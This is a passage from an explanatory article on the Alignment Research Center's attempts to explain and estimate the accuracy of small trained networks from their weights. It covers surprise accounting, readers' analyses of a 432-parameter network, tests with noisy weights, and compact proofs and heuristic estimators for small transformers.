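5. Between these limits, both units are active and Δ = (pa + qc)·x₀ − (p + q)·x₁. The answer is always right here if pa + qc equals p + q.
6. A negative x₀ gives three more wedges in the same way. The middle one requires pb + qd to equal p + q.

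In the trained network, the two sides of each equation agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹). The network therefore switches its answer along a line with a slope of about 1 + 1/2,048 (or 1 − 1/2,048) instead of exactly 1. The angle between this line and the correct one is about 1/4,096 of a radian, and there is one such gap for positive x₀ and another for negative x₀. Pairs of normal inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is the combined angle divided by a full circle, or 1/(2π × 2,048). This is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same precision.

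By the same argument, some features of the weights are accidental. Rescaling removes two of the ten parameters. Only differences between output weights affect Δ, which removes two more, and the overall size of Δ doesn't affect the answer, which removes another. Perfect accuracy would fix two of the remaining five numbers through the equations above. The other three can vary within the stated ranges without changing any answer, so an explanation of the network's accuracy doesn't have to account for their values. In ARC's hand-built network, a, b, c and d are all 1, which satisfies both equations exactly.

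### Whether 40 bits is the right total

ARC scores this explanation by surprise accounting:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten parameters and for whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1.
- 4 bits for comparing the multiples of x₀ and x₁ in the four outer wedges.
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

The calculation predicts the error rate almost exactly, so almost no surprise remains and the total is about 40 bits. By ARC's stopping rule, the explanation is complete if training supplied about that much optimisation. ARC says 40 bits "plausibly matches" the amount training supplied, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle wedges nearly equal.

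This is a judgement, since nobody has measured the optimisation separately. The ten weights take up 320 bits if each is a 32-bit number, but that upper limit is far too high to test the claim. The loss minimised in training also rewards confident answers, so some of the optimisation may have had little to do with accuracy.

The judgement is most convincing for the 22 bits. If random weights made each pair agree this closely one time in 2,048, both would agree about once in four million draws, and a less accurate match would produce more errors. The other 18 bits are less certain. In the derivation above, the ratio of the two multiples in each outer wedge is a, b, c or d, so the 4 bits for comparing them repeat checks already counted in the 14. Two sign checks on p and q can replace four on the output weights, which removes 2 bits. Swapping the hidden units gives an equivalent network with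 the opposite input signs, which removes another bit. The total then falls to about 33 bits.

A lower total makes the explanation better by ARC's standard. But a difference of seven bits changes how rare such a network would be among random ones by a factor of 128, and the word "plausibly" could apply to either total.

Researchers could check this by drawing ten random weights many times and counting how often the error rate is 1 in 13,000 or lower. If the answer is between 33 and 40 bits, finding one such network should take between about 9 billion and 1.1 trillion draws. That may be practical, because the equations give the error rate for most successful settings without running the network. The result would still depend on the distribution the weights are drawn from, which is the reference-class problem described earlier.

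### Where complete analysis stops working

Checking every wedge works only because there are six of them. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the 432-parameter network, each of 16 units can be on or off at each of ten steps, giving 160 switches. Not every combination occurs, but if checking each region adds one bit to an explanation, an explanation covering 14,000 regions would be longer than the weights themselves (at 32 bits each). No amount of optimisation could justify an explanation that long.

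For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. In the smallest network, for example, if a equalled d, b equalled c and p equalled q, then reversing the signs of both inputs and swapping the hidden units would leave the calculation unchanged except for the sign of Δ. A researcher could then check three wedges instead of six. In a trained network such symmetries hold only approximately, so relying on them saves work but introduces some error.

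ARC produced two estimates for the 32-parameter network. The amount of computation each uses depends on which symmetries it exploits, and both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is for the smallest one.

The 432-parameter network needs a different approach. ARC looked for groups of hidden units that receive little input from the rest and worked out what each group computes:

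- Units 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far, counting it as 0 if all have been negative. At each step, unit 2 takes the sum s of the two units' previous values, and unit 4 becomes ReLU(x − s). Their new sum is s + ReLU(x − s), which is the larger of s and x.
- Unit 7 becomes ReLU(s − x), which shows how far the newest number falls short of the largest.
- Unit 6 makes the same comparison but uses only the old value of unit 2, which doesn't yet include the previous number. It therefore gives the largest number with the previous one left out, minus the newest.
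- Unit 1 combines the other four to leave out the number before that.

One way to find the second-largest number in a list is to take the maximum with each number left out in turn. For 3, 8 and 5, leaving out 3 or 5 gives a maximum of 8, but leaving out 8 gives 5. The omission that lowers the maximum identifies the largest number, and the lower maximum is the second-largest. ARC's hand-built network computes all ten of these maximums for its ten input numbers and reaches 99% accuracy.

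The hand-built network shows that the method can solve the task, but not that the trained network uses that method. ARC hasn't matched most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, so they are hard to isolate. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated units.

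ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of this network's 95.3% accuracy based on its weights. It has challenged other researchers to produce one that is as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to match here because the network takes so little computation to run. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million and give the accuracy to within roughly 0.2 percentage points.

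### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

Two readers of ARC's post have published partial analyses. One, in a comment on the post, found that a simple formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in what units 1, 6, 7 and 8 contribute to the next step. The formula adds multiples of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and the multiples depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The commenter called this far from a complete explanation, because it only partly covers how the weights produce this behaviour and leaves out most of the other units.

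Another reader, Martin Keane, found that disabling almost any unit greatly reduces accuracy. Even an accurate account of five units therefore can't explain the network's performance. Keane also found that accuracy rises to 100% when all the inputs except the two largest are set to zero, so the network's 4.7% error rate must come from the other eight inputs.

Keane describes the hidden values as following a spiral over time. The angle on the spiral encodes a position, and an adjustment about a quarter as large encodes whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. If the sequence of active units is known, the remaining steps combine into a single linear calculation for each pair of positions. Three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87–93% when the order is reversed.

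Another participant asked Keane to use this to estimate accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with the linear calculation, but it uses only the two largest numbers. It therefore describes the network under conditions where the network makes no mistakes. A calculation that predicts the 95.3% accuracy would also have to include the interference from the other eight numbers. No one in the discussion gave an estimate that meets ARC's challenge.

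### When an estimate is right by chance

Someone who has never seen the 432-parameter network could guess that its accuracy is 95%. The guess would be off by 0.3 points, which is about the typical error of an estimate from 5,000 sample runs. An accurate estimate for a single network is therefore weak evidence that the method behind it works, especially if the researcher already knew the answer or tried several methods.

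ARC's less compute-intensive remedy is to add random noise to the weights, enough to change the accuracy substantially, and average the estimator's squared error over many noisy copies. ARC tested its estimates for the 32-parameter network this way. A fixed guess of 95% fails this test because the copies have different accuracies.

If noise makes the two sides of each equation in the ten-parameter network differ by 5%, the error rate rises to about 0.8%. An estimator that just assumes the coefficients are equal would still predict no errors, while one that computes the coefficients from the weights would predict the increase.

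Testing a method on copies of a trained network with noise added to their weights shows whether its estimates respond correctly to details of the weights. The copies keep roughly the same mechanism, so the test doesn't show whether the method works for a different one. The noise is random, whereas training may have adjusted small details of the weights to cancel one another. A method that treats such details as random might therefore do well on the noisy copies and badly on the original.

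ARC considers it better to average over networks trained from different seeds, though this takes more compute. It tests whether the method can handle whatever training produces, including different mechanisms and finely adjusted details. AlgZoo has five more trained networks with the same design as the 432-parameter one, using seeds 0 to 4. Five networks are enough to reveal that a method works on only one network, but too few to compare it precisely with sampling. If the errors are normally distributed, the average of five squared errors has a standard deviation of 63% of its expected value, compared with 14% for 100 networks.

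### Proofs and incidental interactions

A mathematical proof can't be right by chance in this way. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

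One network was examined in detail, and the same mechanism was then confirmed in all 151. A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number, then copies whatever it attends to. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four inputs are that small only about once in 7,000 cases.

The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Shorter proofs use the mechanism to avoid most of this work. For example, one proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right on all the relevant lists of this kind, it's also right on lists that mix several smaller numbers.

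Shortening a proof further requires worst-case assumptions about whatever it no longer checks. For example, the last number in the list has a small direct effect on the scores that bypasses the attention head. To avoid checking every combination of largest and last numbers, a shorter proof assumes that this effect is always as harmful as it could be. Position in the list also slightly affects attention. Removing that effect changed average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%, but a proof still has to allow for the most harmful order.

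| Analysis | Approximate number of operations | Result | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that checks every input | 140 trillion | at least 99.92% | 99.92% |
| Proof that checks sets of three numbers | 34 million | at least 95.31% | 99.92% |
| Shorter proof using more of the mechanism | 2 million | at least 70.2% | 99.92% |
| The same, with cheaper approximations of two components | 2 million | at least 61.0% | 99.92% |

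A proof's guarantee weakens most when small errors pass through several calculations. Gross and colleagues approximated the attention calculation by its main pattern, which is about 620 times stronger than the next one, so the error is small. But when they approximated each matrix in the calculation separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their bound was far larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

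A heuristic estimate instead assumes that unexplained interactions are unrelated. Suppose 100 small effects each raise or lower a score by 0.01, and the network makes a mistake if their total reaches 0.5 in the harmful direction. A worst-case bound must allow for a total of 1, so it can't rule out a mistake. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1 in either direction, and it reaches the harmful 0.5 about once in 3.5 million cases.

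The Alignment Research Center argues that interpretability researchers already reason this way. If one neuron in an image classifier detects curves and feeds into a later curve detector, researchers assume that no other neuron cancels the signal unless someone finds one. A proof of what the later neuron does would have to rule out every such neuron.

The weakness of this assumption is that training may select the signs. An alignment that occurs once in 3.5 million random cases requires about 22 bits of selection, which is a small amount for training to supply. If training favoured the harmful alignment, an estimate that assumed random signs would be wrong, but a proved bound would still hold because it applies to these particular weights however they came about. The proofs therefore protect against parameter luck, but the shorter ones do so by guaranteeing far less than the network achieves.

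*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) applies the heuristic approach to a transformer that finds the largest of ten different numbers. The estimator divides the possible values of each internal quantity into ten equally likely groups and stores the average of each group. To combine two quantities, it treats them as independent, calculates all 100 combinations and sorts the results into ten new groups. Repeating this from the attention weights through to the final scores takes about three seconds.

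For the trained network, the estimate was 99.992% and the actual value was 99.990%. This is much closer than the short proofs came, but the results aren't directly comparable. Wu's network takes ten numbers as input instead of four, and its score is the average probability it gives to the correct answer. An estimate can also be too high, unlike a proved minimum.

The close match is also less impressive than it looks, because a guess of 100% would have been off by only 0.01 points. In Wu's more informative test on 100 noisy copies, the estimates followed the actual accuracies reasonably well but were about 2.5 points too high on average. Using more than ten groups consistently lowered the estimates. Wu didn't use the results to tune the method, so the agreement doesn't come from trying many versions and keeping the best.

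Wu had not calculated the total surprise of this explanation, but strongly suspected that it exceeded the amount of optimisation in the network. Wu also pointed out that the permitted total should be lower if the network's behaviour isn't sensitive to its exact parameter values.
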